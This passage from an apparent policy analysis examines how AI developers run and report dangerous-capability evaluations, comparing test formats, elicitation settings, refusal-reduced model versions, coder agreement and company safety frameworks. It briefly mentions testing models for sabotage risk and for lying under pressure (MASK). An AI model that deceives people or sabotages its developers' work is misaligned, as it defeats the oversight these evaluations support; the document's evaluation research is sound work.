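The test's format changed how o3 compared with its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59% on OpenAI's single-answer version, but when SecureBio later ran the multiple-response version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the o3 report would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, even though it scored nine percentage points higher in SecureBio's test.

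Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have saturated the easier format. That is plausible, though 59% would be a surprisingly low ceiling. The result may also be partly due to chance, and the o3 report gave no confidence intervals for this test. SecureBio also used a slightly different set of questions and ran the tests itself, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the format. They do show that two versions of a test can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models.

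Comparisons with human experts have the same problem. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues added expert scores to its chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had faced the multiple-response format and Gemini the single-answer one, as the researchers acknowledge in a note to the chart. This difference favours Gemini because the multiple-response format is harder. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in that format on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI.

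A table would record all three developers as adopters of the VCT. All three gave their models SecureBio's virology questions, but two used one format and the third used another, so the table would be wrong as a count of developers that share a method. If a regulator relied on the table and told a fourth developer to run the VCT, the developer could comply by running the single-answer version, which had shown no difference between o1 and o3.

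LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks from the research organisation FutureHouse, would also score three out of three. Anthropic used four of its parts, Google DeepMind used three and OpenAI used one. The only part all three used was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. OpenAI rewrote it so that the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. This difference is easy to record because OpenAI explained the change clearly.

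### Attempts, tools and refusals

Two developers can use the same questions and answer format and still get very different scores, because elicitation also varies. One important choice is how many attempts the model gets when a single success is enough. If a model solves a challenge in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 93% with 12 attempts and 99.9% with 30.

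In its July 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute recorded that one developer scored multiple-choice biology questions by "consensus@32", which normally means that the model answers 32 times and only its most common answer counts. This can raise a score sharply. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time, it will score about 40% on single attempts but around 90% by consensus. If it gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, it will usually get the question wrong by consensus. The same sheet recorded that another developer counted a long virology task as a success if any of five attempts succeeded.

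The table below shows what the institute's more recent sheet on elicitation, from summer 2026, recorded for the five developers that reported anything. A dash means the sheet contains no mention.

| Developer | Tools | Extra computing time or attempts | Version with refusals removed or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biology and hacking tests | Extended reasoning in most chemical and biological tests; 10 trials per Cybench challenge | Chemical, biological and AI research tests |
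| OpenAI | Biology, hacking and AI research tests | Success in any of 12 attempts on hacking challenges; 4 on a protein task | Provided to outside researchers for biology and hacking tests |
| Google DeepMind | Hacking, AI research and misalignment tests | A longer reasoning mode, Deep Think, in all risk areas | – |
| Meta | Biology, hacking and AI research tests | Results for 1 to 30 attempts on Cybench | Chemical, biological and social engineering tests |
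| xAI | – | – | Dual-use capability tests |

Each column lists four of the nine developers as adopters, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta appear in all three. The Google DeepMind entry on tools comes from the Gemini 3 Pro framework report.

The entries omit large differences in what developers did. Meta let its model submit up to 100 answers per Cybench challenge. It ran some sensitive biology tests on an isolated computer system with no external tools, and described the results as a lower bound. So Meta's entry for tools in biology is correct, but it doesn't apply to all of its biology tests.

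Anthropic used extended reasoning in most of its chemical and biological tests, but the Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's hacking tests as "no thinking", with a separate tool that let the model reason between steps. The hacking tests were not necessarily less thorough, since Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse at hacking with Deep Think than without it. A researcher should therefore record the reasoning setting for each test without assuming that more reasoning brings out more ability.

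The last column matters because a model that refuses a question, such as one about a virus, usually gets no credit for it even if it could have answered correctly. A low score for the released model may therefore show that its safeguards work. A regulator worried about stolen or jailbroken models needs results from a version without refusals, where a low score suggests that the model lacks the ability.

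Developers used to be vague about which version of a model they had tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed reports available in early 2025. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often it still refused. Meta described some hacking tests as "without guardrails", although the models kept refusing requests. Google reported dangerous capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place, while OpenAI gave results for o1 both with and without them.

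Some newer cards make it clearer whether a model lacks an ability or refuses to use it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 separates two results on a test of running online influence campaigns. A "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing, fell well short of running a campaign by itself, and the fully trained model continued to refuse. The results show both that the model lacked the ability and that the safeguard worked.

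### Whether two readers would record the same thing

Whether a report describes a test well enough to count is a matter of judgement, so a second reader may fill in the table differently. Researchers usually measure such differences by having two people code the same documents separately and comparing their answers. The simplest measure is the share of entries on which they agree, but some of that agreement would occur even if both guessed.

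Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the readers achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most that they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two readers go through 50 entries, each asking whether a developer reported a particular method.

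| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 20 | 6 |
| First reader: no | 4 | 20 |

The two readers agree on 40 of the 50 entries, or 80%. The first reader answers yes 52% of the time and the second 48%. If they answered at random at those rates, they would both say yes on about 25% of entries (0.52 × 0.48) and both say no on another 25% (0.48 × 0.52), which makes chance agreement about 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

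Now suppose that the method is rare. Both readers mark the same 2 entries yes and the same 38 no, and each marks 5 others yes that the other marks no. They still agree on 80% of entries, but each marks no 86% of the time, so chance agreement rises to about 76% and kappa falls to 0.17. The raw figure makes the readers look as reliable as before, but they agreed on only 2 of the 12 entries that either of them marked yes.

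Easy entries can inflate the agreement between readers who count evaluation methods. Four of the nine companies in the summer 2026 index published no dangerous capability tests, so almost any two readers would agree on most of those companies' entries. Researchers should measure agreement separately for the companies that did publish results, where the difficult decisions arise. They should also report the four counts behind each kappa, because kappa can be low when a method is very rare, even if the readers disagree on only a few entries.

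Reed and colleagues didn't publish a kappa. They met and agreed on one set of marks, which is useful because a second reader can spot a passage that the first one missed, and discussion can expose a weak argument. But the agreed marks don't show how often the readers disagreed before they met, or whether another group would reach the same result. A persuasive reader can also win the others over to a wrong mark. All three readers had helped to write STREAM, so they may have shared an understanding of its criteria that outsiders would lack.

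The companies' review is a useful check on errors, but it is probably better at catching marks that are too low than marks that are too high. A safety team has good reason to object when a researcher overlooks something in its report, but little reason to object to a generous mark. The researchers published their reasons for each mark, so others can dispute the marks individually, and they accept that reasonable people applying the same rubric might disagree with some. A future count could keep all these steps and add a kappa calculated from the marks the readers gave before they met.

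### What most reports leave out

Readers can't compare details that developers never published. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. It scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on how thoroughly it covered each of nine aspects. The scores measured only the reporting, so a report could earn full marks for admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

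The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it. They averaged only 0.35 for access and resources, which includes the evaluators' level of access to the model, computing power and time. Seven of the 20 reports had some information on this, but none earned 2 points. The reports averaged 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

These scores suggest that an old report is much more likely to be enough to record that a developer used a named test than to conclude that two developers ran it the same way. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across the nine aspects, so a researcher can't assume that a detail in one of a developer's documents also applies to the next. However, the sample is now old, and four of the five developers in the elicitation table above have since reported something about both tools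 and computing time.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into one database, with the aim of making such comparisons routine. The database places each score on a path with up to five levels, rather than storing it with only a model and a benchmark name. The levels are a family of related benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the particular benchmark, the part of it that the developer used, and the scoring rule. For instance, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", published by the firm Artificial Analysis, is its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500.

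The VCT fits this structure well. SecureBio's virology questions would be the family, and the early and final question sets could be separate benchmark entries. The next level could record that xAI used only the text questions, and the scoring rule could distinguish single answers from multiple responses. A researcher could then count adopters at whichever level the legal question required, without recoding the documents.

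The database lacks at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test for 96.5% of its combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path. Only 1.8% of pairs of model and benchmark have results from more than one party. Results from different organisations could be compared in 181 groups, and in just over half of these they differed by more than five percentage points.

That last figure is a reason not to treat results with the same label as interchangeable, but it doesn't show that half of all such results conflict. There are few groups, and the five-point threshold ignores the random variation that a small test produces. A blank field also doesn't prove that the developer kept the setting secret, because much of the data comes from leaderboards and evaluation software, and details in a long PDF may never have reached the database. For now, the project is more useful for organising records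 of dangerous capability tests than for finding them, since researchers still have to extract them from system cards.

In Reuel and colleagues' study, two reviewers also separately classified 730 recommendations from earlier papers on evaluation, and their agreement had kappas between 0.865 and 0.895. This shows that people can code material of this kind consistently when the categories are clear. It doesn't show that they would agree equally well on whether a system card describes a particular test, which the reviewers didn't have to decide.

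### A rule for counting two tests as one method

A count of methods needs a rule that is strict enough to separate the two versions of the VCT but doesn't require every developer to use identical software. The following version draws on the STREAM checklist. Two reports count as using one method if both give these details and the details match:

1. **The questions or tasks.** Both developers used the same version and the same parts, including any images.
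2. **The answer format and scoring.** Both required the same kind of answer, counted the same number of attempts, and used the same kind of grader.
3. **The state of the safeguards.** Both tested the model with its refusals in place, or both tested a version with them removed.
4. **The main conditions of elicitation.** Both gave the model the same types of tool, such as web search or a command line, and a similar allowance of reasoning or computing time.

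Developers should also state which version of the model they tested, though the version can't match between companies. SecureBio, for example, ran the VCT on the later of two pre-release versions of a model. The record should include such a result, with a note on whether the developer changed the model afterwards.

If any detail differs, the researcher should record "same test, different method". If no detail differs but one is missing, the researcher should record "same test, method unclear", even if the developer had a good reason to withhold it. Recording a missing detail as a difference would understate agreement between developers, and assuming a match would overstate it.

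The number of the rule's four details that are needed depends on the legal question. The first two will often be enough for Measure 3.2 of the European code, which concerns the choice of evaluation method. A claim about Appendix 3.2, which concerns elicitation, needs all four. Two developers may still have good reasons to differ on these details, because the appendix ties elicitation to each model's likely misusers and uses.

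Under this rule, the three developers that adopted the VCT in spring 2025 count as using the same test, but it is not established that any two used the same method. The Claude Opus 4 evaluation used a different answer format from the other two. The o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluations both used the early question set and the single-answer format, but neither developer fully described its elicitation, so that pair counts as "method unclear".

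## Safety frameworks and the reports written under them

Developers write safety frameworks before testing a model and system cards afterwards. A framework can therefore show that a developer promised to test for a risk, sometimes with a named method, but not that it ran the test. That evidence comes from framework reports, in which developers describe how they applied the framework to a particular model.

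As evidence of accepted practice, safety frameworks have one clear advantage over system cards: developers commit to tests before they know the scores. A developer writing a system card can leave out a test that went badly. One that commits to a test in advance probably regards it as a sound way to judge risk, which is relevant because best practice under the European code depends on what providers accept. The strength of this evidence depends largely on how firmly and precisely the developer worded the commitment.

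### METR's count of twelve frameworks

The main count of frameworks is the December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR looked for nine elements in twelve published policies and printed the passages it found under each element. Three of the elements concern evaluation. Nine policies have capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. Nine have a testing schedule, and seven state an intention to bring out the model's full ability.

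The number of frameworks rose quickly and then levelled off. The August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 edition covered twelve, and the number was unchanged in December.

METR's quotations are the best feature of the count because readers can use them to check an entry and disagree with it. They also show how much the entries differ. METR counts OpenAI as having capability thresholds because a system that crosses its "High" threshold must have strong safeguards before release. It counts xAI because of a sentence about "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". The total of nine policies with thresholds therefore includes both requirements and measures that a company says only that it may use.

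A missing entry in METR's report is also weak evidence, because METR warns that it may have overlooked a relevant element or that a company may keep separate documents to show legal compliance. METR calls the report descriptive and makes no recommendations in it.

Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index have published frameworks, according to METR's list: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The same five published detailed tests of dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the other four had published neither. The frameworks may have led companies to test and report, or companies that are open about one may also be open about the other. Frameworks do little to fill the gaps in a table built from system cards, because the companies that didn't publish detailed tests didn't publish frameworks either. They help more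 with companies outside the index, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Naver.

### Signatories without a framework

Most of these policies go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen organisations promised to publish a safety framework. The policy database AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields, the signatories also agreed to release details of their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. That deadline probably explains why the count rose from three to twelve by March 2025.

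Four more companies joined later, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. In early December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It listed IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So 60% of signatories (12 of 20) had published a framework, or 70% (14 of 20) if IBM's and Samsung's documents count.

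Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no public safety framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026. The index does not cover the other four.

Researchers should record no more than "no published framework" for Mistral. The company signed the safety chapter of the European code, which requires it to give the AI Office access to its framework, so the office may hold a document that outside researchers cannot count.

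### A shared aim and few shared methods

Developers may agree that they should bring out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation, without agreeing on how to do it. The table below lists the passages METR quotes from the seven policies that it says cover elicitation. "Scaffolding" is software around a model that helps it plan, use tools and carry out long tasks.

| Developer | Stated aim | Technique specified |
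|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Test what a realistic attacker could get from the model | Versions without safety training; "at minimum", basic fine-tuning for instructions, tools and fewer refusals |
| OpenAI | Approximate what an adversary could extract | Highest settings, a version that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds |
| Google DeepMind | Assess systems that people are likely to build with the model | "Appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" |
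| Meta | Account for tools that an attacker might use | None fixed |
| G42 | Avoid underestimating the model | Examples only: prompting, fine-tuning and tool use |
| Microsoft | Understand the model's full capabilities | Fine-tuning, or suitable prompts and scaffolding |
| Amazon | "Determine the outer bounds" of critical capabilities | "Maximal capability evaluations" |

Seven of the twelve policies support the claim that developers should try not to underestimate their models. Only two, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, specify using a version of the model with its refusals removed or reduced, and OpenAI describes this as what its evaluations are "intended" to do. G42's policy mentions overcoming refusals as a purpose but doesn't specify a technique.

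Companies can do more testing than they have promised. Meta and xAI have also reported tests on model versions that refuse fewer requests, although METR quotes no commitment from either company to run them.

Promises to use a particular test are rarer still. In the passages that METR quotes on thresholds, elicitation and timing, only xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, name specific benchmarks. METR notes that both rely on numerical benchmarks more than most companies do, but neither uses its benchmarks to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

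Magic chose the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench as its trigger. Once one of its models scores above 50%, the company must add a full set of dangerous capability evaluations to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. The score determines when Magic must settle on these evaluations, but not which ones it uses.

xAI set two numerical limits. On an internal set of chemistry and biology questions, its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. On MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, the dishonesty rate must stay below 1 in 2. The chemistry and biology limit measures refusals. A model with expert knowledge of weapons would pass if it reliably declined to share it, so the limit is useful for judging safeguards and almost useless for judging ability. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies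 with capability thresholds.

None of the tests that are most prominent in the system cards, such as the VCT or Cybench, appears in those policy passages. Leaving them out is reasonable because developers update frameworks about once a year, and models can saturate a test faster than that. A policy that required Cybench, for example, would now require a test on which Claude Opus 4.7 scores 96%. But because the frameworks leave these tests out, counting frameworks can't show whether the industry accepts a particular test.

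The policies vary just as much on timing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure of training scale that accounts for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements. Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft runs a preliminary assessment at least every six months. A system card may therefore report few evaluations because the developer's policy didn't require them for a small update. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, for example, it explained that its policy required comprehensive evaluations only for a "notably more capable" model.

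G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, can skip in-depth tests if its model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below the danger threshold. G42 then presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This is sensible for a company well behind the frontier. But METR counts G42 among the companies with a schedule for evaluations, even though it may never need to run an in-depth one.

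### What framework reports add

Reports written under a safety framework are stronger evidence that a developer uses an evaluation method than the framework itself, because they describe tests the developer has already run. They also connect those tests to the framework's thresholds, which many ordinary system cards do poorly.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro is a good example, and the company relied on it again for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Future of Life Institute records that Google's biology and chemistry evaluations combined multiple-choice tests, open-ended questions tailored to different kinds of attacker, and red-teaming by stage of attack. Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its "alert threshold" in both fields, an early-warning level set slightly below the point of serious danger. The model gave accurate and usable information, but the information was not novel, complete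 or detailed enough at the critical stages to help poorly resourced attackers significantly. In hacking, the model reached the alert threshold but not the critical level above it.

A reader can follow most of Google's reasoning but cannot calculate the result, because the process is "holistic" and led by experts, and the thresholds are qualitative. The report shows that Google used a group of tests to reach a decision, but not how much each one counted.

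Meta's report on Muse Spark provides stronger evidence that results changed what a company did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta found that the model without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta could not rule out that releasing it that way would contribute substantially to one of the threats in its framework. It added safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model. So Meta treated its tests as a reason to impose safeguards, which is much closer to acceptance than publishing a score. However, Meta's framework sets no score for chemistry and biology at which a model becomes high risk, so outsiders can't tell which tests made the difference.

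Anthropic publishes some of its assessments separately. It released a Sabotage Risk Report, dated 10 February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, and later published an update on alignment risk for Claude Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.7, it referred back to that update instead of starting again. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, quotes the company's conclusion that the risk remained "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". He adds that the wording leaves it unclear whether the conclusion also covers Mythos or puts Opus 4.7 at the same level.

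A report written under a safety framework may assess one model or the company's models together. A researcher who fills in a table model by model and credits each later model with a full new assessment will count the same work several times.

### Running a test without relying on it

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 shows why researchers should distinguish the tests a developer ran from the tests it relied on. Anthropic gave the model AI research tasks and reported the results, but the Future of Life Institute marks these tests as "not used for RSP determination". The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's safety framework.

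Anthropic instead based the decision on the trend in general capability, which showed no sustained doubling in the speed of improvement, and on the responsible officer's judgement that the model was not close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. It treated staff surveys and case studies of the model's failures as background too.

The biology tests had a larger role in the same release. Expert red-teaming and other evaluations found that Opus 4.7 could supply information relevant to catastrophic weapons, and Anthropic concluded that the model needed protections at least as strong as those already in place. A table of reported use would list both the biology tests and the research tasks for Anthropic, while a table of tests that informed a policy decision would list only the biology tests.

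A developer can reasonably run a test and then not rely on it. The result may help researchers spot an unexpected change or keep a series of scores comparable. The test may also no longer measure what the threshold covers. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A set of tasks can approximate that work, but it is much less useful for judging whether AI progress across the company has doubled in speed.

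Still, a regulator should be careful about calling the research tasks best practice just because Anthropic uses them. The company evidently finds them informative, but it did not accept them as a way to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Comparisons between models make reliance even harder to trace. Zvi reads the Opus 4.7 assessment as relying heavily on Mythos, reasoning that if the stronger model did not cross a threshold, the weaker one presumably didn't either. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did "not advance the capability frontier" beyond Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares it with Claude Fable 5 instead. Anthropic still has to test the new model to know that it is weaker. For instance, Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos on two tasks that involved designing biological sequences.

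The tests on the new model support its comparison with an earlier model, but the conclusion about danger depends on the earlier model's assessment. If Anthropic had underestimated the danger of Mythos, it would have carried the mistake over to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Researchers should record when a decision rests on an earlier model and check how the developer tested that model.

### When a developer rewrites its policy

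Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions since then, up to 3.4. METR's December 2025 count quotes version 2.2, so its Anthropic entries describe a policy no longer in force. Google DeepMind and Meta also updated their frameworks in April 2026. Of the five companies in both METR's count and the Future of Life Institute's index, only OpenAI and xAI had the same framework in June 2026 as in METR's count.

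A commitment can seem to disappear from a safety framework while the practice continues, as with Anthropic's hacking tests. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic had no threshold for hacking but promised to test for it with specialised evaluations. The mitigation commitments that the Future of Life Institute lists from version 3.2 cover chemical, biological and similar weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. The institute also marks the policy decision on cyber risk for Opus 4.7 as "not applicable". Yet Anthropic ran three sets of hacking tests on that model and had the UK's AI Security Institute run another.

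The commitment has also moved to a second document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026, which has two levels of concern for hacking. A researcher who compared only the two versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy could report that Anthropic had dropped the subject, while one who read only the system cards would see no change.

A developer can keep running a test but change how it uses the results, and a count of reported tests would miss that change. Anthropic's policy required the dangerous capability tests in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which listed suites of AI research tasks. After rewriting the policy, Anthropic still ran tasks of this kind on Opus 4.7 but no longer used them for the policy decision.

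A developer can also promise more than it reports. In the new version of its framework, Meta commits to a mixture of evaluations for chemical and biological risk, including "automated evaluations, red-teaming, and human studies", but the Future of Life Institute found no new human uplift trial on Muse Spark. Meta may still have kept its promise, since "human studies" is a broad term and a company can run a study without publishing it. However, a researcher counting commitments might credit Meta with a method that would be missing from a count of reported use.

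A yes-or-no table does not show some changes. METR found conditions for halting development in eight policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute reports that these four have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Both findings can be true of the same policy, because METR's table does not grade the strength of a pledge. OpenAI's framework, for example, dates from April 2025, so METR had read the current text when it recorded the element as present.

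Anyone counting commitments should therefore note the version and date of each policy, keep the exact wording, and search the developer's other documents before recording a commitment as deleted. It also helps to note whether the developer wrote that it "will", "aims to" or "may" use a method. Without these details, a later researcher can't tell whether the policy changed or only the way commitments were counted.

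### How far to trust a framework

Safety frameworks are fairly strong evidence of what developers accept in principle. They are public and cover similar subjects, and companies adopt them before knowing how a model will score. Laws such as California's SB 53 increasingly require large developers to publish them, so the sample should depend less on companies' willingness to publish. Frameworks are also better evidence than system cards that companies think they should test dangerous models before release, because a system card may describe a test that a company ran without a settled reason.

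As the quotations above show, safety frameworks are a poor guide to the evaluation methods companies use. Some also make promises about models that did not yet exist. METR notes that certain companies had not trained or released a frontier model and committed to intensive testing only once they were close to doing so. Even a precise promise may have little effect. The Future of Life Institute, for example, found no procedure linking xAI's thresholds to its release decisions.

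The twelve policies also have common origins, so they are not twelve independent judgements. METR introduced the concept in 2023, most of the companies were responding to the same commitments from Seoul, and companies that wrote theirs later could read the earlier frameworks. METR also publishes example drafts and offers to support companies that are considering a policy. Shared language may reflect real agreement, but it may also reflect borrowing, in which case the seventh company to promise "capability elicitation" adds much less evidence than the first.

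## Publications of the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) publishes papers on what several developers do, or think they should do, while a safety framework records one developer's promises. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF in July 2023 to reduce the risks of the most advanced AI and support industry standards, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). The FMF announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. Its *Membership* page lists those six firms, and the news items on its *Publications* page show no later additions.

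The FMF's papers don't cover five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index: xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Four of those five published no detailed tests of dangerous capabilities, so the papers don't help fill the emptiest rows of a table built from system cards. The papers do cover Amazon and Microsoft, which are not in the index.

The FMF also selects for firms that test. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three criteria for members, one of which is a track record of safety "demonstrated through documentation, safety review processes and research and evaluation", so a developer that tested nothing would struggle to get in. If all six members use a method, that is therefore weaker evidence about the industry than if six firms chosen without regard to their testing all used it.

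The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A firm some months behind the leaders can meet this capability criterion, so capability alone probably doesn't explain why xAI, for example, is not a member.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) describes only in general terms how it produces its papers. For *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, issued in July 2024, the FMF interviewed safety experts from member firms and held workshops with them. Its biology papers drew on regular meetings that also included outside biosafety experts. Each member firm has one seat on the board, and most directors work on policy or public affairs. A paper may reflect the view of the technical staff at all six firms, or only wording that none of the six objected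 to.

### The 2025 report on capability assessments

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from April 2025, is the Frontier Model Forum's fullest account of testing. It describes three ways to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability.

In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares a new model with one it has already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model judged safe to release, the developer infers that the new one is safe too. G42's rule for skipping in-depth tests and Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.7 with Mythos both work this way. The assessment takes only days because the benchmarks run automatically.

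A bottleneck assessment starts from experts' views on what stops most people from causing serious harm, such as a lack of laboratory skill. The developer then tests whether the model removes that obstacle, using benchmarks, red-teaming and sometimes a controlled trial. For a model near a danger threshold, this takes a few days to a couple of weeks.

A threat simulation assessment reproduces a large part of an attack, with safe substitutes for the dangerous steps. A human uplift trial in a laboratory is one example. To test for autonomous hacking, the developer might check whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in a test environment.

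In its report's summary, the Frontier Model Forum calls all three types "common". Elsewhere in the report, it says the techniques covered are "currently in use or being developed" and describes threat simulation as the newest of the three types. It offers only "early candidate practices" for measuring results reliably in these simulations, and says human uplift trials take so many resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model. A researcher who read only the summary could therefore record uplift trials as common practice without seeing these qualifications.

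The FMF doesn't say which members use which type of assessment. It calls the report a "field-wide perspective" and says the developers' practices it describes are "primarily" those of its members. Under bottleneck assessments, it does cite some individual examples, including OpenAI's Deep Research system card and Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A count of system cards would already include these, so counting the FMF's references too would record the same tests twice.

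The Forum's list of "commonly used" benchmarks is easier to check. For biology, it names LAB-Bench and WMDP, a set of questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The comparison of three developers' reports from spring 2025 supports listing LAB-Bench, since all three developers had used some part of it, though not the same parts.

### "Do", "may" and "should"

The report describes what developers do, but it also presents options and gives advice, often in the same paragraph, so researchers have to code it sentence by sentence. These four examples all come from the report.

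| Wording | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Firms do | "Most frontier model developers maintain assessment teams that are separate from model development teams" | Adoption by most of a group whose members the FMF doesn't name |
| Some firms have begun | "some developers have also begun to develop dashboards" | Early use by a few |
| Firms may | "Some developers may also at times choose to implement preregistration processes" | An option, with no evidence of adoption |
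| Firms should | "Testing windows should build in some flexibility" | Advice, with no evidence of adoption |

Only a statement that firms do something, or have begun to, is evidence of adoption. The FMF is unusually clear about dashboards that track a model's abilities during training, which it introduces as "not currently established practice". It says that firms may preregister a test, which means writing down the method and scoring rules beforehand, but adds that this "may sometimes be undesirable", so the sentence would be poor support for a claim that the industry preregisters its tests.

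A statement that uses "may" can also describe a real practice. The Frontier Model Forum writes that "many developers may also prespecify levels of performance increase or timeframes" that trigger a fuller assessment, and Anthropic's and Microsoft's frameworks contained such triggers. The researcher should still leave the FMF's sentence out of the count and include the two firms based on their own frameworks, which identify the developer and state the trigger's terms.

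Lists of "common good practices" are harder to code because they don't separate what firms do from what they should do. One such list includes keeping a version of the model with reduced refusals for testing. Four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index reported using such a version or providing one to outside testers, which fits the reading that firms do this. Items without outside support of this kind are best coded as "unclear".

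Advice still has some value in a legal argument as evidence of what providers accept. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes it as "current best practice" for firms to use several tests together to decide whether a model has crossed a hacking threshold. This suggests that six providers accept the principle, though it doesn't show that any member follows it. A member that relied on a single benchmark would find it awkward to explain why its practice differed from this advice.

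A precise enough statement from the FMF could help estimate the reporting rate, the share of a method's users that publicly report using it. For example, if the FMF wrote that most of its six members run a certain test, that would mean at least four do. If only two had reported the test in their system cards, at most half of its users would have disclosed it. The sentence about separate assessment teams is close to this form, but it concerns staffing and refers to "frontier model developers", a group that may be wider than the membership.

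### Other papers on evaluation

Most of the FMF's earlier papers provide vocabulary for describing evaluations. In December 2024, the FMF published two taxonomies of safety evaluations, one for pre-release tests in general and one for biology. The FMF says the biology taxonomy sorts tests by method and area of knowledge. A taxonomy is not evidence that developers use the tests it describes, but it can help a researcher who needs categories for a coding rule, since developers are more likely to recognise categories their own staff helped draft.

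The May 2025 paper on biosafety thresholds describes an emerging consensus on the level of ability at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. It also offers initial guidance on the evidence for that decision. As the safety frameworks showed, agreement on a threshold does not imply agreement on a test. The FMF left third-party assessment out of its April 2025 report and covered it in a separate report in August. Third-party tests belong in their own column because a developer can report one without having run the method itself.

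The FMF's March 2025 paper on reporting tiers sorts information about biological tests into what developers should make public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. The FMF describes this as preliminary thinking across its member firms. The paper matters for counting methods from system cards because several members may be leaving out the same detail based on a shared view of what is safe to publish.

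### The papers of 2026

The February 2026 report on hacking comes closest to a count of adoption. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks in it and names the members that cite each one. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite Cybench. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Each of the other seven is cited by one member, so no benchmark is cited by more than half of the members.

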